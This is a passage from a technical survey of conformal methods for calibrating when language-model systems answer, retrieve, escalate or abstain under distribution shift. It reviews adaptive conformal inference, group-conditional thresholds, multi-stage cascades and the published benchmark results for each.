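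Under a shift, the operator could set the answer rate directly from unlabelled deployment prompts, but estimating the overall accuracy and the share of right answers released would require weights. In the 100-question example, the weights would reduce the effective sample size to 64 and raise the standard error of the accuracy to about 5.7 points.

**Stability-compensated thresholds.** Wang and colleagues' repair for the linear form starts from an anchor, a threshold already known to be safe. The anchor's margin η is its answer rate times the gap between α and its selective error rate. The method then looks for a higher threshold that takes in at most h more calibration questions, where

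(1 − α)h ≤ (n + 1) · η · (1 − q).

Here q bounds the chance that the anchor itself fails the check on the calibration set.

Suppose the system answers 40% of questions at the anchor and gets 5% of those wrong, with α = 0.10 and n = 999. Then η = 0.02, q is about 0.08 and h is at most 20. The answer rate can therefore rise by only about two percentage points, even though the anchor's error rate is half the limit. On three question-answering datasets, Wang and colleagues found useful gains over the anchor when the anchor's margin was large, but cautious behaviour when the margin was small. If the anchor isn't known in advance, the operator also needs separate labelled data to certify the anchor's margin.

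The proof assumes that a new question's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the calibration scores. Under that assumption, twenty extra questions account for at most 2% of new questions, but under the shift in the example, twenty specialist questions would account for about 5%. A weighted version would have to limit the total weight of the added questions instead of their number. The operator would also have to certify the anchor's margin for the deployment mix.

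## Setting thresholds from observed outcomes, groups or new labels

Importance weights correct for a shift only if the operator can estimate them well and the chance of error on each question stays the same. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs neither condition. It adjusts the threshold after each observed outcome, without estimating how the questions have changed. Operators can also avoid weights by setting a separate threshold for each kind of question, or by labelling some deployed questions and calibrating again. All three approaches need information beyond the prompts themselves.

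### Adaptive conformal inference

Questions arrive one at a time, and the operator keeps a working error level that starts at the limit α. For each question, the operator computes the threshold as if the working level were the limit. After learning the outcome, the operator updates the level:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − error).

Here the error is 1 if the system erred on that question and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the level by 0.0045 and a question without one raises it by 0.0005. Nine questions without errors therefore cancel one error, so the level has no net change when exactly 10% of questions produce errors.

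Gibbs and Candès designed the method for prediction sets, where an error is a set that omits the correct answer. Their long-run bound has a short proof.

1. If the level falls below 0, the system returns every possible answer. It cannot err, so the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the system returns an empty set. It must err, so the level falls. A single step changes the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
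2. Adding up the first T updates gives α_end − α_start = γ × (αT − number of errors). Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

average error − α = (α_start − α_end) / (γT).

Since the level stays in a fixed range, the average error is within (max(α_start, 1 − α_start) + γ)/(γT) of α. The proof makes no assumption about where the questions come from, so the bound would hold even if an adversary chose them. With the values above, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 points after 10,000. It is tighter for error rates above the limit. The level starts at 0.10 and can fall by at most 0.105, so after 1,000 questions the error rate can exceed the limit by at most 2.1 points.

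For an abstention system, an error is a wrong answer that the system releases. When the level is below 0, the system abstains and cannot err, so the upper limit on the error rate still holds. The lower limit fails because a system that answers everything may get every answer right. The level would then keep rising during an easy period and permit a long run of errors afterwards. Capping the level at 1 prevents this and leaves the upper limit intact.

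The update needs labels only for answered questions, since abstaining never counts as an error. But the labels have to arrive promptly. If each one arrives 200 questions late, the system can release 200 wrong answers before the label for the first one lowers the level.

Even when labels arrive promptly, errors can cluster. By the equation in the second step, the error rate over any window of K questions exceeds α by the fall in the level divided by γK. With γ = 0.005, a system at a level of 0.10 could release 23 wrong answers in a row before the level dropped below 0. If an easy period had raised the level to 1, the system could release 223.

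The bound also holds when the risk score is useless. A system could answer everything while the level is positive, abstain on everything while it is negative, and still meet the limit in the long run. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) discusses a similar criticism by Bastani and colleagues, that the method may reach the right average by alternating between thresholds that are too strict and too lenient.

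A larger γ makes the method adapt faster but also increases these swings. In theory, γ should be larger when the distribution changes faster, but operators rarely know how fast it will change. The 2021 paper used γ = 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of share prices. Prediction sets with a fixed level failed badly for some companies, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets stayed near their 90% target.

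The 2022 paper's method, DtACI, removes the need to choose γ. It runs eight copies of the update with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and averages their levels, giving more weight to copies that have performed well recently. It has a performance bound for every interval of a chosen length, which depends on how much the ideal level moves during that interval. In simulations where the shifts suddenly grew and later shrank, DtACI adjusted its step size faster than an earlier method that weighted all past results about equally. With its usual settings, the long-run error rate can differ slightly from α, but Gibbs and Candès found the difference negligible in practice.

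### PromptShift-CRC

An operator who observes outcomes could also weight past prompts by their similarity to the new one. *PromptShift-CRC* tests whether adding these weights to the update works better than the update alone.

The method forecasts a ceiling on the loss for each new prompt. The loss is a number between 0 and 1, such as one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct option. If the ceiling is above 0.5, the system intervenes by abstaining, retrieving documents or asking for a review. A violation occurs when the actual loss is above the ceiling, which means that the forecast failed but not necessarily that the system released a wrong answer. The target violation rate in the main tests is 10%.

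1. Give each past prompt a weight that falls with the distance between its embedding and the new prompt's.
2. If the new prompt is unlike the past ones, move weight to the most recent prompts, whatever their content.
3. Set the ceiling at the weighted (1 − α_now)-quantile of the past losses, with a correction that makes it more cautious when one prompt has a large weight.
4. After observing the loss, update the level as in adaptive conformal inference, with a violation as the error.

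The long-run bound from 2021 holds here for any weights, even random ones, because its proof requires only two facts about the ceiling, and neither involves the weights. The ceiling is infinite when the level is below 0, so a violation is impossible, and it is below every possible loss when the level is above 1, so a violation is certain. Better weights can only change when the violations occur and how low the ceilings can be.

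The paper also bounds the chance of a violation on the next prompt. Like DS-CP's bound, this one includes terms the operator cannot compute. Sampling error alone adds about 11.5 percentage points to the bound for the online rule at an effective sample size of 375, the average on MMLU.

The first experiments used five types of simulated stream, each with three abrupt changes and run 30 times. The table gives the violation rate over the first 150 steps after a change and the highest rate over any 120 steps.

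| Method | After a change | Worst 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calibration set | 80.2% | 98.6% |
| Recent window, no update | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 21.4% | 38.7% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Short recent window with the update | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| DtACI | 7.9% | 15.8% |

Without the online update, the violation rate after a change rose from 0.090 to 0.214. Removing the similarity weights made almost no difference, and using the update with a short window of recent prompts worked slightly better than the full method.

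A method can also reduce violations by setting higher ceilings, which lead to more interventions. To account for this, the researchers ran the window-only rule with five window lengths and plotted its violation rate against its average ceiling. At the same average ceiling, PromptShift-CRC's violation rate was within 0.0055 of this curve in every setting, sometimes above and sometimes below.

The next experiments used real model outputs, arranged in blocks so that the type of prompt changed abruptly. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered questions from MMLU and from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-2 continued passages from RealToxicityPrompts, and the loss was the toxicity of the continuation.

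- On MMLU, the violation rate after a change was 9.8% for PromptShift-CRC, 9.9% for the short window and 9.0% for DtACI. A fixed calibration set gave 9.7%, so there was almost nothing to correct.
- On TruthfulQA, PromptShift-CRC and the short window differed by about 0.1 percentage points. The model chose the correct answer on only 24% of the questions.
- On RealToxicityPrompts, the rate was 14.4% for a fixed calibration set, 9.5% for PromptShift-CRC, 10.0% for the short window, 9.3% for the longest window and 9.7% for DtACI.

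At equal average ceilings, DtACI matched or outperformed PromptShift-CRC in most settings. On MMLU, DtACI was 0.84 points below the window-only curve, while PromptShift-CRC was 0.07 points below it.

On MMLU, the methods would have been useless in practice because every one flagged at least 99.9% of steps for intervention, even though the model answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. The ceiling depends on the losses for similar or recent prompts, not on the model's confidence on the new question. It is below 0.5 only when about 90% of the comparable prompts had low losses, and none of MMLU's four broad categories came close to that. A threshold on a risk score for each question could have separated confident answers from doubtful ones.

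On MMLU, topic also predicted the highest losses poorly, and the similarity weights were nearly uniform, with an effective sample size of 703 out of 768 prompts. The researchers found no consistent gain from sharper weights, streams in which earlier topics returned, or a looser target at which the relevant loss quantile varied more between categories. A new prompt's distance from past prompts did not reliably predict violations either.

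PromptShift-CRC does have the advantage of not requiring anyone to choose a window length. The shortest window did best on the simulated streams, and the longest did best on RealToxicityPrompts. PromptShift-CRC always did better than the worst window.

### Why the evidence on weighting differs

DS-CP and CoFact, the weighted methods for language models, both improved on the standard threshold. These results are compatible with the ones above because the competing methods had different information. DS-CP and CoFact use no outcomes from deployment, and their main competitors were calibrated in advance. In PromptShift-CRC, the competing online rules use the loss on every earlier prompt. Weights can recover part of what a fixed threshold loses, but they add little once the operator observes outcomes and corrects for them.

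The MMLU shifts also differed in severity. The DS-CP experiments calibrated on one subject and tested on another, while PromptShift-CRC calibrated on 256 questions from several subjects, with at most 45 from any one. The PromptShift-CRC paper did not run DS-CP or CoFact, but tested a simplified density-ratio rule with the online update added. In the simulations, this rule had a violation rate of 9.1% after a change, almost the same as PromptShift-CRC's.

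An operator who learns promptly whether most answers were right therefore has little reason to estimate a density ratio. An operator who never learns this, or learns it months later, cannot use the online methods, and for that operator the results of PromptShift-CRC are not evidence against weighting.

### A separate threshold for each group

Operators who cannot predict the mix of questions can require the error limit to hold in every group separately. Suppose group g makes up a share s_g of deployed questions, and the system answers a share a_g of them and gets a share e_g of those answers wrong. Summing over groups,

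joint error rate = Σ s_g a_g e_g,

selective error rate = Σ s_g a_g e_g / Σ s_g a_g.

The joint rate is the average of the groups' joint rates, a_g e_g, weighted by their shares of the questions, and the selective rate is the average of their selective rates, e_g, weighted by their shares of the answers. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so a limit on either rate that holds in every group also holds for any mixture of the groups. The operator does not need to know the shares, which can change every day.

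For example, suppose the system answers 50% of routine questions, with 6% of those answers wrong, and 10% of specialist questions, with 9% of those answers wrong. The selective error rate is 6.5% if half of all questions are specialist and 7.9% if 90% are, and it cannot exceed 9% under any mixture of the two. The answer rate is not protected from changes in the mixture, and falls from 30% to 14% as the specialist share rises from half to 90%.

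Conversely, a limit that holds for every mixture must hold in each group, since a mixture may consist of one group alone. This makes group thresholds stricter than the weighted rule. In the 100-question example, the weighted rule released two errors on the 20 specialist calibration questions under a joint limit of 10%, but a separate threshold could release only one. Twenty questions are too few to certify any threshold for a selective limit of 10% with 95% confidence.

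Group thresholds also require the system to identify each question's group. Like group weights, they assume that only the group sizes change.

### The hierarchical group method

Small groups are the main practical difficulty. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, domains below and difficulty levels within each domain. Its method, HG-CRC, calculates a threshold for each node from the Clopper–Pearson bound on the selective error rate. It divides the permitted failure probability δ by the number of nodes so that the error limit can hold at all of them at once.

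HG-CRC first tries a question's most specific group. If that group has no certified threshold, or if the question's risk score is above the threshold, it tries the next broader group. The broader groups therefore receive only the questions left unanswered at narrower levels, which tend to be harder, and HG-CRC calibrates each broader group's threshold on those questions.

The researchers tested HG-CRC on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% limit on the selective error rate. Without a distribution shift, Qwen3-4B with a single threshold answered 84.9% of questions with an average error rate of 7.0%, and exceeded the limit in 11% of trials. With HG-CRC, it answered only 47.8%, with an error rate of 1.8%, and never exceeded the limit in 500 trials. For Llama-3.1-8B, switching from a single threshold to HG-CRC lowered the answer rate from 69.5% to 47.5%.

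The formal guarantee has a gap because HG-CRC tries 100 thresholds at each node and takes the largest that passes, without dividing δ by 100 as learn then test would require. The single-threshold rule has the same gap, which may partly explain why it exceeded the limit in 11% of trials when δ was 5%. The paper attributes these failures to the small calibration sets, but random variation in the finite test sets could also have contributed.

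Another experiment changed the mix of difficulty levels between calibration and testing. Easy, medium and hard questions each made up a third of the calibration set, but half of the test questions were hard and a sixth were easy. A single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, while separate thresholds for the three levels never did. These levels came from the model's own risk score, which could have exaggerated the effect. When another model's score defined difficulty instead, the single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% and 36% of trials, and the separate thresholds did so in 2%.

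Much of this protection came from answering fewer questions. When the single threshold was lowered until the model answered only as many questions as it did under HG-CRC, it protected the worst-off group about equally well for Qwen and Llama, both with and without the shift. This required knowing HG-CRC's answer rate on the test questions. An operator with a single threshold would not know how far to lower it, whereas HG-CRC finds a cautious setting automatically.

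Group thresholds do not protect a group that is missing from the calibration data. In the difficulty-shift experiment, the researchers calibrated on easy questions alone and tested on hard ones. When the model's own risk score defined difficulty, the system answered no hard questions, a result that follows almost directly from the definition. When another model's score defined difficulty, Qwen answered some hard questions and got 23.3% of those wrong, more than twice the limit. When the threshold came from hard questions, the system answered no easy ones, although a threshold calibrated on easy questions would have let it answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

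### Labels from the new distribution

The most direct way to handle a missing group is to label some of its questions. The same paper measured how many labels this takes when Llama's questions change from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to ARC Challenge. The table shows the share of ARC questions that the system answered.

| Calibration data | 25 ARC labels | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
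| ARC only | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro and ARC pooled | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

Calibrating on MMLU-Pro alone gave an answer rate of 28.8%, and reweighting it with an estimated density ratio raised this to about 38%. The unlabelled prompts were therefore as useful as between 50 and 100 labels, provided the weighted threshold also met the error limit, which only labels could confirm. With 25 labels the system could not answer any questions, because even 25 correct answers out of 25 leave an upper bound of 11.3% on the error rate. With 100 or more labels, adding the MMLU-Pro questions to the calibration set reduced the answer rate, probably because these harder questions kept the threshold low.

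New labels don't help if the model is too weak. When the system moved from one set of open-ended questions to another, it answered nothing, even with 500 new labels. Thresholds calibrated only on the new dataset failed too, so transfer cannot be the whole problem, although the paper concludes that thresholds do not transfer between such datasets.

Unlike weights, new labels also correct for shifts in the system itself. When the researchers switched Qwen to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold gave a selective error rate of 20.3%. Recalibration reduced it to 6.7%, but the answer rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

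### Training the risk score on shifted data

Operators can also prepare for unfamiliar questions by training the risk score on data that include a shift. The idea goes back to *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* by Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020). They trained a separate model to predict when a question-answering system would be wrong, and included examples from outside the system's training domain. This helped even when those examples came from a different domain than the test questions. At 80% accuracy, the system answered 56% of questions, compared with 48% when it relied on its own probabilities.

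A score trained this way has no error guarantee on a new dataset. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) acknowledges this about its own score, which was fitted on one set of questions and used on another. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined a score trained on shifted data with certified thresholds. They studied models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message.

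Their risk score is a logistic regression on signals such as the entropy of the model's probabilities, the gap between the two highest, the number of options, and whether the model changes its choice when the options are reordered. They trained it on familiar tasks and on two datasets used as proxy shifts, one of science questions and one of emotions expressed in text. Neither proxy dataset appeared in the tests.

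The system has a separate threshold for each regime, meaning a distribution for which the operator has labelled data. Saeed and colleagues certified these thresholds with the learn-then-test method, on data they had not used to train the score. The system assigns each input to the regime whose inputs are most similar to it. If none is close enough, it applies the threshold for familiar tasks or the one for the proxy shifts, whichever is stricter. The guarantee covers only the known regimes.

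Saeed and colleagues therefore measured how often each rule failed on new shifts. Nine shifted datasets and three training runs gave 27 tests per rule for each model size. The shifts included new subjects, new proportions of the correct options, inputs that no option fitted, and reordered or reworded options. The table shows the results for a selective error limit of 10%. All the rules used fine-tuned versions of Qwen3. "Pooled" means that one threshold came from the familiar and proxy data together.

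| Rule | 0.6B: tests over the limit | 0.6B: answer rate | 4B: tests over the limit | 4B: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, pooled threshold | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Prediction set with a single option | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |
| Learned uncertainty score, pooled threshold | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| SHIFT-JEV with regime thresholds | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |
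| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for all inputs | 3 of 27 | 32.8% | 2 of 27 | 52.7% |

For the smaller model, the learned uncertainty score failed a third as often as the highest option probability, although the two scores ranked errors almost equally well within each dataset. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one cut-off on the highest option probability does not transfer between tasks with 4 and 77 options, whereas the learned score accounts for the number of options. The prediction sets failed often because they control set coverage, not the selective error rate.

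Assigning inputs to regimes made little difference because it could change a threshold only when the proxy data gave a stricter one than the familiar data, which rarely happened. Using the stricter threshold for every input led to the fewest failures, but the researchers chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other shifts. The 27 tests also reuse the same questions across training runs, so the counts are less informative than those from 27 independent tests.

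With a 5% limit, SHIFT-JEV had no failures for either model, but it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and only 1.4% with the larger one. The learned scores also did not help every model. For Phi-4-mini without fine-tuning, using the highest option probability as the score never led to errors above the 10% limit, and adding SHIFT-JEV's extra signals to the simpler learned score raised the average error rate from 5.2% to 7.9%.

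In a final test, Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned the models on several of the new datasets and used 160 labelled examples from each to certify a new threshold. On a set of customer requests that included many outside the listed categories, the smaller model answered 44.5% with an error rate of 4.5%, and the larger one answered 67.0% with an error rate of 3.5%. Both models still abstained on every input from a set of banking questions with 77 options. On financial news, the smaller model answered about 1% of inputs and got 40% of those wrong, and the larger one answered about 7% and got 27% of those wrong. The smaller model also exceeded the error limit on the familiar tasks, with a rate of 11.6%. Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 examples fragile and recommend larger sets of labels.

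## Using thresholds to retrieve and escalate as well as answer

A single threshold on one risk score can only separate answering from not answering. The weighted limit on the joint error rate also applies to systems that retrieve documents or escalate questions (pass them to a person or a stronger model), if the operator calibrates the whole sequence of steps together. Limiting the error rate among answers, or among the answers from one step, requires the same more demanding methods as limiting the selective error rate.

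### A policy with two thresholds

With four possible actions, the policy works as follows.

1. The model answers without documents and the system computes a risk score. If the score is at most τ₁, the system releases the answer.
2. Otherwise the system retrieves documents, the model answers again with the documents in its prompt, and the system computes a new risk score.
3. If the new score is at most τ₂, the system releases the second answer.
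4. Otherwise the system abstains or escalates, according to a rule fixed in advance.

Calibrating each threshold separately on all the labelled questions can understate the second stage's error rate, because that stage receives only the questions that the first stage rejected. Suppose that retrieval, run on all of 1,000 questions, gives 800 answers with scores below τ₂, and 40 of these are wrong, an error rate of 5%. If the first stage has already answered 500 of those 800 questions, and they account for only 10 of the 40 errors, the second stage releases the other 300 answers with 30 errors, and its error rate is 10%.

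The operator can't reuse the labels from the first answers either, because retrieval changes the answers. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that the model did about equally well on many questions with and without documents, but got a noticeable share right only with them. It also found that documents can distract the model on easier questions. Retrieval changes the scores too. A passage about the wrong person can make the model confident in a wrong answer, so a score of 0.3 may mean a different risk before and after retrieval.

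One repair is to choose τ₁ on separate data and calibrate τ₂ only on the questions that the first stage rejects. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses a similar restriction for prediction sets. Its first stage decides how many answers to sample, and its second stage filters them, using only calibration questions for which sampling produced a correct answer. If the stages have error limits α and β, the probability that the final set contains no correct answer is at most α + β − αβ. With limits of 5% and 10%, the bound is 14.5%, and the measured rates on TriviaQA were 12.5 to 13.8%. Because the errors accumulate, each stage needs a stricter limit than the whole system. Some combinations also need extra assumptions. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the first stage's guarantee holds for any distribution, but the end-to-end guarantee requires a monotone relation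 between the stages.

### Choosing the thresholds together

A more direct remedy treats the pair (τ₁, τ₂) as a single rule. The operator runs both stages on every calibration question, including those the first stage would answer, and stores each answer with its score and label. Testing another pair then takes only arithmetic. The loss on a question is 1 if the policy releases a wrong answer at either stage, and 0 otherwise.

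Each question keeps the importance weight of its original prompt at every stage. This works because a given prompt leads to the same scores, documents and answers as before, as long as the models and the document collection stay the same. The operator doesn't need a second density ratio for the questions that reach retrieval, because the ratio among those questions is the original weight times a constant.

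The weighted risk rule requires a loss that never falls as the threshold rises. In *CascadeFilter*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) study a small model that sorts documents, first from extracts and then from the full text, before passing the hard cases to a large model. They show that the loss meets this requirement for only one of the two thresholds. Their result implies that, in the policy above, raising τ₂ with τ₁ fixed can add errors but not remove them. Raising τ₁ sends fewer questions to the second stage, so it removes an error whenever the first answer was right and the policy would have released a wrong one after retrieval.

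An operator can therefore fix τ₁ on other data and apply the weighted risk rule to τ₂ alone. If the weights are known, this gives the exact average guarantee on the joint error rate. If no τ₂ passes, the system has to abstain on every question, because even the strictest τ₂ does not remove the first stage's errors.

Searching over both thresholds may let the system answer more questions, but it requires a correction for the number of pairs tested, as in learn then test. A grid of 32 values for τ₁ and 64 for τ₂ has 2,048 pairs. If the operator splits a failure probability of 5% equally among them, certifying a 10% selective error rate for any one pair takes at least 101 answers with no errors, compared with 29 for a single pair chosen in advance.

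He and colleagues reduce this penalty by testing in a fixed order. For each τ₁, they start with the strictest τ₂, relax it one step at a time and stop at the first failure. For each τ₁, the search can certify an unsafe pair only if the first unsafe pair it tests passes, so the failure probability needs to be split only among the 32 values of τ₁, not among all the pairs. The minimum falls to 62 answers, and a finer grid for τ₂ does not raise it. For weighted questions, the main term of the Bernstein margin grows by about 39% with this method, compared with about 75% with the equal split.

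### The three error rates in one example

Suppose the calibration weights add up to 1,000, so that the weighted counts describe 1,000 deployed questions.

| Outcome | Questions | Wrong | Error rate within the row | Share of all questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 500 | 20 | 4% | 2% |
| Answered after retrieval | 300 | 30 | 10% | 3% |
| Escalated | 200 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
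| All released answers | 800 | 50 | 6.25% | 5% |

The joint error rate is 5%. A limit on this rate protects an operator with a fixed budget for errors, such as one who pays a refund for each. The calibration test also counts the new question as a possible error, so if that question has a weight of 1, the rate becomes 51/1,001, or 5.1%. This pair would fail a 5% limit but pass a 6% one.

For users who receive an answer without knowing which stage produced it, the relevant figure is the observed selective error rate of 6.25%, which is within a limit of 7% but not one of 5%. Users whose questions need retrieval face an error rate of 10%, and neither of the other limits protects them. If these users tend to ask about rare diseases or small countries, they may get the worse answers every time. A separate limit on answers after retrieval would protect them, but the operator would have fewer answers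 with which to certify it. If all the weights were equal, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance would be about 8% for all answers and about 13% for those after retrieval.

The last column adds up because every entry is a share of all the questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use this to split a joint limit into one allowance per stage. They fix the thresholds, run the whole cascade on a fresh calibration set for each stage, and use the cascade only if (errors + 1)/(n + 1) is within the allowance at every stage. The joint limit then holds on average if the calibration losses and the new loss are exchangeable. A failed check also shows which stage exceeded its allowance. But in the example, a 3% allowance for the second stage lets that stage's own error rate reach 10%.

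The experiments used a very loose limit of 45%. On MMLU, the cascade released wrong answers to 16.7% of questions, against 18.0% for a cascade with one system-wide check. The smallest model alone would have met the limit, with an error rate of 25.3%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method performs under a strict limit.

### Joint calibration with retrieval

Jia and colleagues tested the two-threshold policy itself, with abstention as the last step. Their method controls the selective error rate with a failure probability of at most δ. It uses 40% of the calibration questions to pick a promising starting pair of thresholds and assigns all of δ to that pair. It then tests the pair on the remaining questions with an exact binomial calculation. If the pair passes, the method transfers its share of δ to the neighbouring pairs, each with one threshold a step looser. Of all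 the pairs that pass, it picks the one that answers the most questions. Safe pairs tend to be adjacent, so this wastes less of δ than splitting it equally among all pairs.

The tests covered eight models and three sets of factual questions, with 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The table gives the number of correct answers Llama 3.2 3B released under the strictest selective limit tried on each dataset. "None" means the method found no thresholds it could certify.

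| Method | TriviaQA, 11% limit | SQuAD v2, 11% limit | Natural Questions, 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 988 | None | None |
| Retrieval for every question | 1,390 | 1,546 | 489 |
| Both stages, calibrated separately | 1,028 | None | None |
| Both stages, calibrated jointly | 1,643 | 1,484 | 447 |

Joint calibration did better than separate calibration on all three datasets. On TriviaQA, where the model often answers correctly without retrieval, the two-stage policy released 18% more correct answers than retrieving every time. On the other two datasets, the model alone was too unreliable to certify, and retrieving every time gave slightly more correct answers. The main benefit of the two-stage policy on those datasets is that it makes fewer retrieval calls.

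Jia and colleagues also capped the use of retrieval. With a 15% error limit and no cap, Llama 3.2 3B answered 77% of TriviaQA questions. With a 20% cap, it answered 66% (53% without retrieval and 13% with it). But under the stated policy, every question not answered immediately goes to retrieval, which is 47% of questions here. The cap therefore seems to have limited the number of answers released after retrieval, not the number of retrievals. An operator who wants to limit cost would need to count retrievals.

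### Other rules for escalation

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one score and one threshold to decide whether to release an answer or to abstain, try again or escalate. Its preferred score measures how closely an answer's embedding agrees with those of other answers to the same question. The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the distance from a reference answer, and it counts only if the system releases the answer. Conformal risk control then limits the average loss over all questions.

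On four question-answering datasets with a 20% risk limit, the average severity of errors was 86.0% lower in released answers than in withheld ones. When the score was a judging model's grade, the reduction was 46.5% after calibration and about 9% with a fixed threshold. These figures measure how well the rule separates good answers from bad ones, not the error rate of released answers. The test answers included deliberately added noise, which may have made them easier to separate.

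Pang and colleagues save model calls by calibrating on batches of answers. With G batches, the safety term is 1/(G + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 batches, regardless of how many answers each contains. One version averages the losses with random weights, which make the threshold more stable. These weights are unrelated to importance weights and don't correct for distribution shift.

A single threshold divides questions into those the system answers and those it doesn't, and the guarantee limits errors only in the first group. That is enough if the system abstains on the second group. But if it tries those questions again and releases the new answers without a further check, the guarantee doesn't cover errors in them. A third action that produces an answer therefore needs its own score and threshold.

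*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) chooses a model for each question before any model has answered. Its gate, a logistic regression on the prompt's embedding, sends the question to either Mixtral-8x7B or GPT-4, which costs about 24 times as much. Both models are old, so the figures mainly illustrate the design. A violation occurs when the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one would have been right. The gate uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to limit, with 90% confidence, the share of violations among the questions sent to the cheap model.

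On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gate had a 30% limit on violations. It sent 36.7% of questions to the cheap model, with violations on 28.0% of those, and cut the cost by 35%. A threshold tuned on validation data without a safety margin sent 59.6% and exceeded the limit, with a violation rate of 31.7%. On MMLU, with a 20% limit, the gate sent 90.3% of questions to the cheap model, with a violation rate of 19.1%, and cut the cost by 87%. Sending every question to the cheap model would have given a violation rate of 21.6%, only slightly above the limit.

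This definition counts a question as safe when both models get it wrong, so the limit protects users against a loss of quality relative to GPT-4 but not against wrong answers in general. If both models were wrong on 15% of the routed questions, a 20% limit would allow 35% of the cheap model's answers to be wrong. The proof also has a gap, because the search takes the lowest threshold that passes without correcting for how many it tried. The proof relies on the violation rate changing in one direction as the threshold rises, which was true of over 99% of steps in the tests.

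*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) chooses a set of models for each question and combines their answers by a vote. It calibrates the set to contain at least one model with the right answer. A "null" model stands for abstention and counts as right when every real model is wrong. Across four benchmarks and seven models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best version averaged 62.1% accuracy, against 60.9% for the best router that picks one model and 57.1% for the best single model. It used up to 58.6% fewer model calls than a vote among all seven.

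The guarantee applies only to the set, so the vote can still produce a wrong answer. On CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, the sets met their 10% limit, but only about half of the final answers in the accuracy tests were correct. The system can also fail to abstain when it should, because it abstains only if the set contains no real model. If the set contains the null model and a real one, and every real model is wrong, the set counts as a success in calibration, but the system still gives a wrong answer.

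The guarantees of Pang and colleagues, Uddin and Bauer, and Hao and colleagues assume exchangeability, and those of Jia and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution. None corrects for a change in the mix of questions. With known weights, the weighted risk rule could replace the calibration step in *RACER* and in a version of *Taming Variability* without batches, because their losses are monotone. The other two methods use binomial counts and, like COIN, would need a weighted bound or rejection sampling.

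### Errors and costs after escalation

In all the limits above, an escalated question counts as having no error, but the person or model that receives it can still be wrong. In the 1,000-question example, suppose reviewers answer all 200 escalated questions and get 15% of them wrong. That adds 30 wrong answers to the system's 50, so 8% of all questions get a wrong answer, even though the system's joint error rate is 5%.

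An operator who uses a reviewer's average error rate can easily underestimate this addition, because escalated questions are usually harder than average. If a reviewer gets 5% of ordinary questions wrong, that rate predicts 10 errors on the 200 escalated questions, not 30. The method in *UCCI* (2026) finds the cheapest threshold for passing questions to a larger model, but it assumes that the larger model is equally accurate whichever questions it receives. The paper calls this its most restrictive assumption.

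Some methods measure errors against the reviewer's judgments, so they cannot detect the reviewer's own mistakes. In *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a primary model acts when it scores one option clearly above the rest, and otherwise refers a shortlist to a "guardian", which can be a more cautious model or a human expert. The loss is the guardian's highest score for any option minus its highest score for an option on the shortlist. The loss is therefore zero whenever the shortlist includes the guardian's top-rated option, even if that option is wrong.

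He et al. state the missing term, which is the large model's own error rate. Their system's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the large model minus that error rate. With 90% agreement and a large model that is wrong on 5% of documents, the guaranteed accuracy is 85%. In their tests, with GPT-5.5 as the large model and a 90% target for agreement, average accuracy against the benchmark labels was 93.8%, and 14.6% of documents went to the large model. They draw their calibration sample from the collection that the system will process, which avoids a distribution shift but requires new labels for each collection.

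A fallback that returns an answer can leave errors uncounted in the same way. When every stage in the cascade of Sun and colleagues rejects a question, the system returns the most confident of the rejected answers. For one variant without a formal guarantee, the reported error on MMLU was 9.3%, but the accuracy of all delivered answers was 86.7%. The remaining 4% were wrong answers that the reported error left out.

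To include reviewers in the guarantee, the operator has to collect their answers to the calibration questions that the policy would escalate, and count each wrong answer as a loss. This loss is no longer monotone in τ₂, because a stricter threshold can replace a correct answer from the system with a wrong one from the reviewer. The operator therefore has to either test whole policies or give the reviewers a separate allowance and certify it as another stage. In the example, allowances of 5% for the system and 3% for the reviewers give a limit of 8% on all final answers.

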